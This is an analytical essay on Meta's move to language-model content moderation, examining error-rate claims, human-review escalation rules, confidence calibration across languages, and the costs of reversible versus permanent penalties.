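Meta has changed what it leaves to software twice since the start of 2025. In January of that year, it stopped using software to look for every kind of violation and focused on serious ones, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, saying that scanning for everything had caused "too many mistakes". Mistakes then fell, but Social Media Today points out that a company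 removing far less content will naturally make fewer of them. Meta's proactive detection of bullying also fell by 20%.

The second change extends automation again, this time with language models. EMARKETER describes an early, cautious use in which the models cleared posts from reviewers' queues when Meta was sure the posts broke no rule. An error in this process leaves a rule-breaking post up but removes nothing. By May 2025, Meta was saying that language models performed better than people in "select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) named one of these areas, the detection of accounts impersonating celebrities.

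Meta published its full plan, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, on 19 March 2026. The company promises to put AI first only where it has consistently outperformed the existing systems in all of the company's tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the policies, train the models and measure the results. They will also make the "most complex, high-impact decisions". Meta's two examples are making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and informing law enforcement when the law requires it.

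Both examples depend on the consequences for the user, not the kind of content. The plan doesn't say that a person will decide whether a post is satire. It promises that a person will make the final decision if the owner of a disabled account appeals, but not that a person will approve disabling the account in the first place.

Meta (2026) also said in its public announcement that technology is better suited to the repetitive review of graphic content and to any area where offenders keep changing tactics, such as drug sales and scams. The case for scams is good, since speed matters and victims can often confirm the fraud. "Graphic content" is too broad a category, because it includes both the thousandth copy of an execution video, which no moderator should have to watch again, and a new photograph from an air strike, whose purpose is hard to detect even though the gore is easy to spot.

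Meta published these early test results:

| Area | Reported result | Information needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Log-in scams | Stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many the system missed or wrongly blocked |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Found more than twice as much as review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes | The number of mistakes before and after |
| Celebrity impersonation | Cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% | How many parody and fan accounts it removed |
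| Scam adverts | Cut views of adverts with scams and other serious violations by 7% | Total views, and legitimate adverts blocked |

The company also describes a case where software detected that somebody had logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step alone would look harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggested a stolen account. A machine can use this kind of context better than a person can, because the platform has already recorded all of it.

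None of these results concerns hate speech, satire or war footage. They support automating decisions that already meet the criteria for it. Meta also says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but they may be less accurate in some languages than in others.

The plan reduces Meta's reliance on outside contractors. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta employs thousands of contract reviewers and did not say how many it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta aims for nine in ten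 for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denied this and said the models did better work.

### Do Meta's models make fewer mistakes than people?

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been a "mess". According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, especially outside English, and removed posts that broke no rule. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found they no longer existed. Another said users with complicated cases now had much more trouble reaching anyone who could help, even if they knew somebody at the company.

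Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made, on average, 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing against violating content and found 10% more actual violations. The Financial Times had reported the same two figures months earlier. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the figures came from tests since March.

Suppose, for example, that human reviewers remove 1,000 posts and are wrong about 100 of them. This error rate is close to the one Meta published for the third quarter of 2025, when more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, although those figures include automated removals. With 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, the new system would make 87 wrong removals and 990 correct ones. The share of removals that are correct would rise from 90% to about 92%, which is a worthwhile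 gain on Meta's scale but still leaves about one removal in twelve wrong.

Total mistakes can also fall while mistakes on some kinds of content increase. Suppose 80 of the original 100 mistakes involved scams and nudity, and 20 involved satire and political speech. If the new system reduced the first group to 60 and increased the second to 27, the total would be 87. Meta's figure of a 13% reduction would then be accurate, but an employee would also be right to complain that the system handled nuance worse than people had.

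In its statement, Meta also didn't identify the "humans" in the comparison, who could have been its own specialists or contractors working quickly through a queue. The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If the tests used similar decisions as the correct answers, the models would have been marked correct for repeating some of the reviewers' errors. Meta has told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own Muse Spark model for this work, and results from one model may not hold for the other.

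The employees' accounts are good evidence of what an average leaves out, such as which teams are gone and what sort of mistake keeps recurring. They can't establish how common the mistakes are. Staff who handle complaints mostly see cases that went wrong, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may be biased against the replacement, though Meta has at least as strong an incentive to view it favorably.

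Meta's percentages measure how often the system decides cases correctly, but employees also complained that its mistakes have become harder to correct. Both could be true. For example, if staff used to reverse half of 100 mistakes and now reverse a quarter of 87, the number left uncorrected rises from 50 to about 65.

Meta could resolve much of this by giving the same posts and the same context to the new system and to its usual reviewers. Independent experts would then judge the verdicts without knowing which came from a machine. The sample should include posts that neither the system nor the reviewers flagged, since otherwise nobody can estimate recall. It should also include extra posts from rare categories, because a random sample may contain few of them. Bluesky's 1,000 random posts contained only 27 harmful ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates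 of 10% and 8.7% at the usual 5% significance level, Meta would need roughly 8,000 removals each from the system and the reviewers. It would need about that many for each language or policy it wanted to assess separately, which is a small number for a company of its size.

Separate results matter because mistakes do more damage in some places than in others. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a commentary from a digital rights network, says that Meta's 8,000 job cuts in May 2026 included integrity staff and warns that past moderation failures have let online abuse turn into persecution offline. If the new system did better on scams in English and worse on political speech in Bengali, a global average would mostly reflect whichever category had more posts. To test the employees' other complaint, Meta should also publish the number of appeals, how long they take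 and the share that succeed, from before and after the change.

### What the Oversight Board and the EFF want

The Oversight Board shares Meta's hopes for language models but wants outsiders to be able to examine the evidence. Days after the March announcement, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, the Board's four co-chairs, welcomed the plan on its behalf in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They expected that it could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some horrific material. They had doubts about how the models would handle sarcasm, humour, coded language and fast-moving crises, and about bias and invented facts. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones, and called for independent oversight whether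 people or machines moderate.

By October the Oversight Board had begun research on guidance for the whole industry. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) says the research will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It also asks the public how companies should route cases, escalate them to people and audit the models. The access could let the Board check claims like the 13% figure, but because it is confidential, others can't check them unless the Board publishes its findings. The Board has not drawn up a list of decisions that only people may make.

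The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more distrustful of automation. In April 2020, when the pandemic had sent many moderators home, York and McSherry (2020) argued in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable* that platforms should promise to restore human review as soon as the crisis eased. They wrote that software couldn't read nuance as people do and barely worked in some languages. They also feared that the emergency measures would outlast the crisis. The EFF did approve of YouTube withholding penalties on accounts unless it had high confidence in a violation, and of Twitter limiting itself to temporary suspensions.

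The emergency measures did become permanent. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, accept this and ask under what conditions companies should use AI. They now acknowledge that automation can spare moderators terrible work, though the people who train the models face similar material. They also concede that better models might reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations. Their main worry is that errors harm journalists, activists and minorities most. For instance, removing extremist content has destroyed evidence of war crimes that human rights investigators could have used.

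The sequel, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (2026), makes eight recommendations. The EFF wants software to help moderators rather than replace them, and it calls for regular bias audits and prompt appeals decided by human moderators. It also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation. To show the danger, it cites leaked Meta documents, according to which the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time, presumably meaning that 77% of the deletions were mistakes. That figure comes from older classifiers, so it is a reason to test the new models in Arabic but not evidence that they fail there.

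The first recommendation is hard to apply as written. Machines already replace people in blocking spam and known illegal images, and nobody would gain from reversing that. The demand for human appeals is more practical, and it goes further than Meta's promise, which mentions only appeals against disabled accounts. The European Commission has counted 165 million challenges over two years, or about 226,000 a day, across all the platforms that report to it. At two minutes each, about 940 people working eight-hour shifts every day could decide them all. At ten minutes each, it would take about 4,700. These staffing estimates cover only the EU and would grow if appealing became easier, but they are far smaller than the 480,000 reviewers TikTok alone would need to check every upload.

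## How should a system decide which cases to send to a person?

It makes sense to send a case to a person when the review costs less money than the errors it is likely to prevent. The system can use that comparison to set a cut-off for which cases to send.

### The cost of a mistake and the cost of a review

Let *p* be the chance that the machine's verdict is right, *E* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a review. Acting on the verdict has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. If reviewers never made mistakes, sending the case to one would cost *R*, so the system should trust the machine when

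(1 − *p*) × *E* ≤ *R*, or equivalently *p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*E*

If an error costs $10 and a review costs $0.50, the system should send a case to a person when its verdict has less than a 95% chance of being right. The expected loss from an unreviewed verdict is $0.30 at 97%, which is less than the review costs, and $1 at 90%, which is more.

Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, and a later section covers how often. If they are wrong with probability *q*, the expected cost of sending them a case is *R* + *q* × *E*, and the cut-off becomes 1 − *q* − *R*/*E*. Reviewers who err 10% of the time lower it from 0.95 to 0.85. The air-strike photograph's score of 0.91 is between these two cut-offs. If that score is an accurate probability, the system should send the photograph to reviewers if they never err, but remove it without review if they err 10% of the time.

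That result depends on using an average *q*. A reviewer who is wrong about 10% of all posts may be wrong about only 3% of sarcastic captions, while the classifier is least accurate on them. With a *q* of 0.03, the cut-off is 0.92, so the photograph goes to a person after all.

The rule also explains why platforms use two thresholds. Suppose a wrongful removal costs $10, a missed violation costs $5, and a human review that is always correct costs $0.50. The system should remove a post when the chance of a violation is at least 0.95, leave it up when the chance is at most 0.10, and send everything in between to a person. If a wrongful removal costs $100 instead, perhaps because the penalty is permanent, the upper threshold rises to 0.995.

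*E* is the weak point because a company knows what it pays reviewers, but nobody has a dollar figure for the harm of removing an important news photograph, and the company bears little of that harm itself.

### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea of a classifier that may decline to answer to C. K. Chow, who studied such classifiers in 1957. Chow's rule is to decline when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed level. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which declining counts one-fifth as much as an error. The classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and declines in between. It answers "yes" whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the scores need to be accurate only near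 the cut-offs.

Chow's rule assigns the same loss to every rejection, which assumes that the person reviewing the cases is equally good at all of them. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel dropped that assumption in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced "learning to defer". In their hypothetical example, a model that detects melanoma is poor at recognising a form without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Likewise, a model should defer less often on cases from a group the reviewer is biased against. They proved that Chow's rule is the special case of learning to defer in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

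Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad and reviews carry no penalty, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about the case. Adding a penalty for the expert's time gives the cut-off above, with a separate *q* for each case.

They also found a flaw in training the model first and deciding afterwards when to defer. A simple model trained this way spreads its limited capacity over all the cases, including those the expert would have handled perfectly. If the model and the deferral rule are trained together, the model can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly. But this requires the company to have records of its reviewers' decisions as well as the correct answers, and to collect them again when the reviewers change.

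### When reviewers run out of hours

So far the rule assumes that a platform can buy as many reviews as it wants at $0.50 each, but in practice it has a fixed number of reviewers on shift. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves that the best use of limited reviewer hours is to send people the cases where their advantage over the machine is largest.

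A system should send people the cases where review would prevent the most errors, which may not be the cases the machine is least sure about. Suppose the machine has a 55% chance of being right about an ambiguous joke and a reviewer has a 60% chance. For a post in regional slang, the machine has an 80% chance and the reviewer has a 98% chance. A system that sends the least confident verdicts first would choose the joke, although reviewing posts like the one in slang would prevent more than three times as many errors.

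Wu and colleagues represent the scarcity of reviewers' time as a "shadow price", an extra charge per review that rises until demand fits the hours available. If the shadow price is $1, a $0.50 review effectively costs $1.50, and the machine's cut-off for acting alone drops from 0.95 to 0.85, assuming perfect reviewers. Staff cuts therefore lower the cut-off even if nobody changes the policy or the model.

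The value of a reviewer's time also changes during the day. Lykouris and Weng, in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), criticise fixed thresholds because the number of posts and the number of reviewers both fluctuate. During a crisis, a rule that sends every post scoring between 0.8 and 0.99 to review fills the queue with more posts than reviewers can read in time. On a quiet night, the same rule leaves reviewers idle while the system makes avoidable mistakes on posts just outside that range. Their alternative estimates how much harm a review could prevent while people are still seeing the post, and queues the post only if that estimate, suitably weighted, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. In their simulations, this did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

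Lykouris and Weng's model also accounts for reviews that come too late to do much good, like many of Bluesky's labels on threats, and for the effect of escalation on learning. The system gets new labels only for posts that people review, so if it wrongly dismisses a whole category, it never receives the examples that would correct it. Lykouris and Weng therefore set aside some reviewer time for posts whose labels would teach the system most, with no more than one such post waiting at once.

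*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a pipeline in which software ranks tweets and people review the top of the list. The pipeline could not substantially reduce exposure to hate speech with the number of moderators that platforms report. Hiring enough reviewers to prevent most engagement with hate speech would cost less than the maximum regulatory fines. Full automation could not replace reviewers in any language studied, because it either removed a great deal of harmless content or missed much of the hate speech. On average, 38% of the tweets in the highest-scoring 0.5% were offensive but not hateful.

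Longer shifts are a poor way to add capacity if tired reviewers make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a reviewer's accuracy as varying with the number of cases already handled, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. Because *q* changes over a shift, the cost rule may assign a case to a person in the morning and an identical case to the machine at the end of the day.

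### A second model that predicts the first one's mistakes

All these rules need an estimate of *p*, and language models don't supply a reliable one. The most detailed attempt to produce a reliable estimate for moderation is *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), by Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Zefr. Their system gets a verdict from a language model, then uses a second, much simpler model to estimate whether the verdict is right.

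The language model must answer with a single digit, which makes it easy to read off the probability it gave to each possible answer. It returns 0 if the content does not fall under the policy and 1 if it does. It returns 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, for instance because a transcript is missing or a video frame is unclear, and 3 if the definition is inconclusive because the policy doesn't cover the case or contradicts itself.

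The second model receives three groups of predictors:

- Measures of how the probability was spread over the possible answers. These include the probability of the top answer, its lead over the runner-up (the "top-2 margin") and the entropy, which is high when several answers are about equally likely.
- The confidence that the language model states in words, both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five bands from very low to very high.
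- Flags that record whether it answered 2 or 3.

Bachar and colleagues also tried having the language model reason step by step, but this inflated its confidence and made the estimates worse, so they left those results out. Meta's team had the same problem with its reasoning models.

The second model is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the predictors with a penalty on large weights. The penalty helps because many of the predictors measure nearly the same thing. The system then converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1 and accepts any verdict that scores above a threshold. Training takes about 800 labelled cases for one dataset and 3,500 for the other.

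The first dataset, from OpenAI, has 1,680 English texts labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, labelled for death, injury and military conflict, for drugs, alcohol and tobacco, and for children's content. The researchers tested nine language models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, all of them since superseded. For comparison, they set thresholds on the top answer's probability, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the entropy, each on its own. They also tested a policy of trusting every verdict.

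On the English texts, the second model was better at spotting errors for all seven language models that had results. With GPT-4o-mini, the AUC rose from 84% to 93%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is guessing. Results on the videos were mixed. The AUC rose from 84% to 89% for GPT-4o-mini but fell from 75% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

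For GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, using the second model instead of the best simple measure cut the reported cost from $132 to $38, a 71% reduction, and the number of cases sent to people from 331 to 148. On the videos, the cost for GPT-4o-mini fell from $37 to $22, but for Qwen3-14B and Llama the second model saved nothing over the simple measures.

### Why the best cut-off was not 0.36

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of an error. They based the review cost on reviewers' pay and the error cost on the business Zefr would lose if undetected errors drove customers away. Under the rule derived above, the system should trust any verdict with at least a 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 chance of being right. Above that threshold, a review costs more than the expected loss from an error, even when the verdict is probably wrong. Yet they report that the best threshold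 was consistently near 0.5.

Part of the explanation is that the paper's formula counts each caught error twice. When the system trusts a wrong verdict, the formula adds the full cost of the error. When the system sends a wrong verdict to a person, the formula adds the cost of the review and subtracts the cost of the error avoided. Either adding the error's cost in the first case or subtracting it in the second would be correct alone, but doing both makes escalation look twice as valuable as it is. For accurate probabilities, the formula's minimum is at 1 − 0.64/2 = 0.68.

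The reported optimum matches neither figure, likely because the scores are not accurate probabilities. The language models were right 80% to 90% of the time on the videos, so the researchers discarded many correct verdicts to balance the second model's training set. They also tried different weights for errors and correct verdicts. A model trained this way tends to underestimate how often verdicts are right. For example, if training dropped half of the correct ones, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real chance of about 0.67. The search for the best threshold also covered only 0.35 to 0.70, so the optimum of 0.36 was near the bottom of the range.

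The double counting affects the dollar figures too. The English test set contained 150 wrong verdicts, and trusting everything cost $127, so an error cost about $0.85 and a review about $0.54. From these prices and the reported totals, it is possible to work out how many errors each method caught with GPT-4o-mini and what it would have cost under ordinary accounting:

| Method | Cases reviewed | Errors missed | Reported cost | Reviews plus missed errors |
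|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Top-2 margin | 331 | 47 | $132 | $219 |
| Second model | 148 | 50 | $38 | $123 |

The second model is still far better than the top-2 margin, because it catches nearly as many errors with less than half the reviews. But it saves only about $4 compared with having no reviewers. For the other six language models, the same calculation gives totals of about $128 to $164, so having no reviewers would have been cheaper, slightly in some cases and much more in others.

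This is mostly due to the prices. When a review costs 64% as much as an error, it saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, 68% of the verdicts that the second model sent to review were wrong. With a $10 error and a $0.50 review, the same 148 reviews would cost $74 and prevent $1,000 of errors. The paper says its conclusions hold at other cost ratios, but its sensitivity figures are hard to accept. For GPT-4o-mini on the English texts, they show the total cost rising from 38 to 78 when the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.4, even though reviews are cheaper and the threshold is the same.

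A platform using this method should therefore choose its threshold by adding up, on a sample of ordinary traffic, what it would spend on reviews and lose through errors. It should also decide whose losses count. Zefr's measure includes the loss of a customer who leaves, but not the loss to a user whose lawful post is removed.

### Missing evidence or a gap in the policy

Codes 2 and 3 also let the system send doubtful cases to different places, which may prove more useful than the savings. Bachar and colleagues would send a case to a senior reviewer if the evidence is inconclusive, and use it to revise the policy or retrain the model if the definition is inconclusive.

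The air-strike photograph could receive either code. If a model can't determine whether the caption is sarcastic, it lacks evidence, which a senior reviewer can look for. But if a campaign group reposts the picture on an anniversary and the policy doesn't specify whether that counts as news, more research into the picture won't help. If each reviewer decides alone, the platform will get different answers and have to settle the same question every time somebody reposts the picture.

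A code of 3 should prompt both a provisional ruling on the post and a question to the policy team, because someone still has to decide the anniversary post while that team deliberates. Seniority alone does not help with a code of 2 either. If a transcript is missing, the senior reviewer needs a way to get it.

The evidence for this part of the system is weaker than for the rest. Removing the two flags from the second model raised costs, clearly for two of the Gemini models. This shows that the flags help predict errors, but not that the language model picked the right reason for its doubt. The models raised these flags in fewer than 5% of cases, though they were wrong in 10% to 20% of the videos, so many errors came with a confident 0 or 1.

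### Errors that confidence does not reveal

A system that sends only low-confidence predictions to a person will miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested language models built to screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Several of them gave most of their predictions a confidence between 90% and 100%. Even the better models had an average calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) of more than 10 percentage points. If only predictions below 95% confidence went to a person, such a model might pass on very few of its mistakes.

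Calibrating a model's confidence scores is not always enough. As Grimbly points out in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. Escalation requires scores that are lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and whether a model produces such scores depends on the task.

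How well a model's confidence identifies the cases to pass on depends on the task. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Hossen, Rahman and colleagues had small models pass their least confident answers to larger ones, with no people involved. When half the answers could be passed on, choosing them by confidence beat choosing at random by 2.5 to 5.6 percentage points on sorting texts by topic. On difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, it gave no reliable advantage, because the small models were often confident and wrong. Better selection could have helped there, since a perfect selection would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20% to 25% for selection by confidence. These were very small models, and the confidence of larger ones may be more reliable, but a platform can't assume that confidence will work for satire because it works for spam.

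Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. An ambiguous case resembles both violating and permitted examples, so a classifier will usually give it a middling score. A novel case resembles nothing in the training data, so its score could be anything. The coded Polish post about curtains may have been a novel case, if the filter had learned only from open threats. To catch such cases, a system has to measure how much a post differs from its training examples, separately from how likely the post is to break a rule.

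No measure for choosing cases will catch every mistake, so a platform should also send people a random sample of the verdicts with high confidence scores. If automatic removals are supposed to be 99% accurate, a sample of 1,000 should contain about 10 mistakes. Finding 50 would show that accuracy is closer to 95%. At $0.50 per review, the sample costs $500, and it provides labels the system would otherwise never receive.

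### One threshold, many languages

Companies often set a confidence threshold on English data and apply it to every language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) found that when models moved from English to other languages, their accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 percentage points but their confidence fell by only 1.8. A verdict with a confidence of 0.95 in Tamil is therefore less reliable than one with the same confidence in English.

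This can harm speakers of other languages in two ways. The system may make more mistakes without flagging them, or it may send far more of their cases to a queue. *XDecideBench* (2026) found both. With thresholds meant to keep errors at 5% in English, the error rate in German and French rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On a test of classifying requests to a voice assistant, errors mostly stayed near the target, but the models accepted fewer decisions. One model accepted 46.8% of its decisions in English and 10.8% in Swahili. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) warns that speakers of those languages can wait longer for an answer when the remaining cases go to people.

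The usual advice is to set a separate confidence threshold for each language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* measured how much work this takes. Only about 200 labelled examples per language were needed to bring accuracy on accepted answers to 94.7%, close to the 95% target, but the method leaves more for people to review in languages other than English. At that standard, the models could answer 85% of questions in English, 73% on average in other languages, and 60% in Tamil. That leaves people 15% of questions in English and 40% in Tamil, so the platform needs enough reviewers who read Tamil.

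Grimbly found a much larger gap in 16 African languages. On multiple-choice exam questions, the AUC of the models' confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. At the error rate they had in English, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Adjusting the confidence scores for each language improved their calibration but left that 7.6% unchanged, because it didn't change how they ranked the answers. A new threshold can't fix the ranking either. Part of the gap may come from question difficulty, since confidence also ranked answers poorly on the hardest English questions.

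*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) recommends allocating reviewers by language and treating a high escalation rate as a reason to collect training data, not to lower the standard. Another option is to escalate a post when the system reaches different verdicts on two versions of it. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tested this for hate speech moderation on Tamil posts and on posts that mix languages. Escalating on low confidence sent 78.6% of the Tamil posts to review. Escalating on disagreement sent fewer to review and let less hate through, but it wrongly flagged more harmless content among the mixed-language posts.

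### A speech in Pakistan's parliament

Sending a case to a person doesn't settle it if another reviewer would have decided differently. In May 2023 a small Pakistani news outlet posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a politician addressing parliament in Urdu. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", and compared such killings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding.

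The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) describes how Meta escalated a news outlet's post. Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times between June and September 2023. Ordinary reviewers looked at two of the resulting reports. One found no violation, and the other found that the post broke the rule against inciting violence. The outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts an additional review, so the post stayed up pending that review. Meta's policy and subject experts then decided the post was allowed, and Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, which agreed in April 2024.

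Each step of review handled fewer cases, with more context, than the one below it. Meta's experts considered the outlet's record and the whole speech, in which the politician counted himself among the guilty. The Oversight Board asked Meta 18 questions and consulted specialists in the language and politics of Pakistan, who explained that politicians there often exaggerate like this. This took time, and the ruling came two months after the February national election, for which the speech mattered most.

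What moved the post up was the identity of the account, not the disagreement between the reviewers. Without cross-check, the second reviewer's verdict might have removed a news report that 20,000 people had shared. A better trigger would be the disagreement itself, and the cost rule shows when it is worth paying for. Suppose that two reviewers each err 10% of the time, independently. They will both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, and they will disagree in the other 18%. If a senior reviewer who is always right costs $5 and takes only the disagreements, the expected cost per case is

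2 × $0.50 + 0.18 × $5 + 0.01 × *E* = $1.90 + 0.01 × *E*

A single reviewer has an expected cost of $0.50 + 0.10 × *E*, where *E* is the cost of an error. The longer process is cheaper once an error costs more than about $16. For a $100 error, it cuts the expected cost from $10.50 to $2.90. The saving will be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

Unclear policy also contributed to the reviewers' disagreement, and more review could not fix that. The Oversight Board found that Meta told reviewers to consider context but didn't explain how to distinguish a figurative threat from a credible one. The Board had asked for that guidance in earlier cases. When the outlet posted the video, the exception for posts that raise awareness of a threat appeared only in Meta's internal instructions. Meta added it to the public rule that December. In the terms used by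 Bachar and colleagues, the case was both a 2 and a 3. Experts could supply the missing context for this speech, but only a clearer policy would help reviewers judge later ones.

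## What should happen when content is ambiguous and the penalty cannot be undone?

If Meta had removed the video report of the Pakistani politician's speech while its experts reviewed it, the Oversight Board's ruling would have restored the report only after the election. Meta could have reversed the removal easily, but voters would have missed the report when they needed it.

### What a reversal can repair

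An action is formally reversible if the company can undo it, and practically reversible if undoing it puts the person back roughly where they were. The table ranks common actions from easiest to hardest to repair, and its entries are judgements.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | How much does that repair? | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a warning screen | Yes, at once | Nearly everything | Some viewers |
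| Pausing uploads for a day | Yes, and the pause can expire by itself | Most of it | A day's sales or topical posts |
| Removing a post but keeping a copy | Yes | Part of it, less as the news ages | The audience at the time |
| Disabling an account but keeping its data | Yes | Part of it, less with every week | Income, customers, access to other services |
| Reporting a user to the police | Only by sending a correction | Little | Privacy, if the police search; perhaps reputation |
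| Erasing a post or an account's data | No, unless somebody else has a copy | Nothing | Evidence, photographs, messages |

Timing can change the order. Pausing a candidate's account on the day before an election may do more damage than removing a three-year-old post.

The first two columns differ most for a disabled account. Meta can restore one quickly, but McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that small business owners who lose an account can lose their livelihood, and other users their whole photo library. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta flagged the accounts for deletion in March 2026, alleging fraud. Hanson appealed,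 but a week later Meta refused, told her it would permanently delete her information and said she could not request another review. Meta could still have reversed the ban then, but not after the deletion. Keeping the data for longer would have cost the company little, although it would also have to keep data on actual fraudsters.

### Ban now, or hold for a day?

Suppose a classifier is 90% sure that a long-established account is running a scam. The platform can ban the account now or take a provisional measure, which is a limited, reversible action such as pausing uploads while a person reviews the case. In this example, a wrongful ban does 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the platform uses, and a one-day hold does 2 units of harm to an innocent user. A violator still does 1 unit of harm during the hold, perhaps by answering people who have already replied to the scam. The review takes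 effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm and is always right.

If *p* is the chance that the account really is breaking the rules, the expected costs are

banning now = 100 × (1 − *p*)

holding and reviewing = 1 + 2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p*

At 90% confidence, banning now has an expected loss of 10, compared with 2.1 for holding. An immediate ban has the lower expected loss only when confidence is above about 98%.

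The result depends heavily on the figure of 100, which varies with what the user has built on the account. For an account created this morning, the figure might be 5, in which case banning at once is the better choice above 50%. Platforms need this exception because staff cannot review every fake account one by one. Facebook disabled 1.7 billion of them in the first three months of 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*.

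The harm that a violator does during the hold matters as well:

| Harm during the hold | Cost of holding at 90% confidence | Confidence above which an immediate ban is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 98% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 94% |
| 10 | 10.2 | 90% |
| 50 | 46.2 | 66% |

Holding a case is also much less useful if the company can't review it within a few days. If both the innocent user's losses and the violator's harm grow by the same amount every day, then at 90% confidence the hold stops being worthwhile after about eight days. Bluesky's median delay before labelling a threat was 10.8 days.

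Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of cases, wrongful bans add 1 to the loss from holding accounts, bringing it to 3.1. Reviewers will also release some violators, but each release would have to cause a loss of more than about 77 before banning everyone immediately became the better choice. Overconfident software is a bigger problem because it will ban accounts that the platform should have held.

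### The objection from urgent threats

Waiting a day seems reckless when somebody has threatened to kill a named person. In the last row of the table, a platform should ban at 66% confidence, even though about one in three users banned at exactly that level did nothing wrong.

The harm in that row comes from whatever the hold fails to stop, but a platform can choose a stronger hold. It can hide the threatening post at once and block the account from posting or sending messages. For that day, the hold stops everything on the platform that a ban would stop. If the stronger hold does 5 units of harm to an innocent user instead of 2, and leaves a violator no extra opportunity to do harm, an immediate ban is the better choice only when the probability of a violation is above about 99%. An urgent threat is a good reason to act within seconds, but the action doesn't need to be permanent that soon,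 because permanence makes no difference until the hold would have ended.

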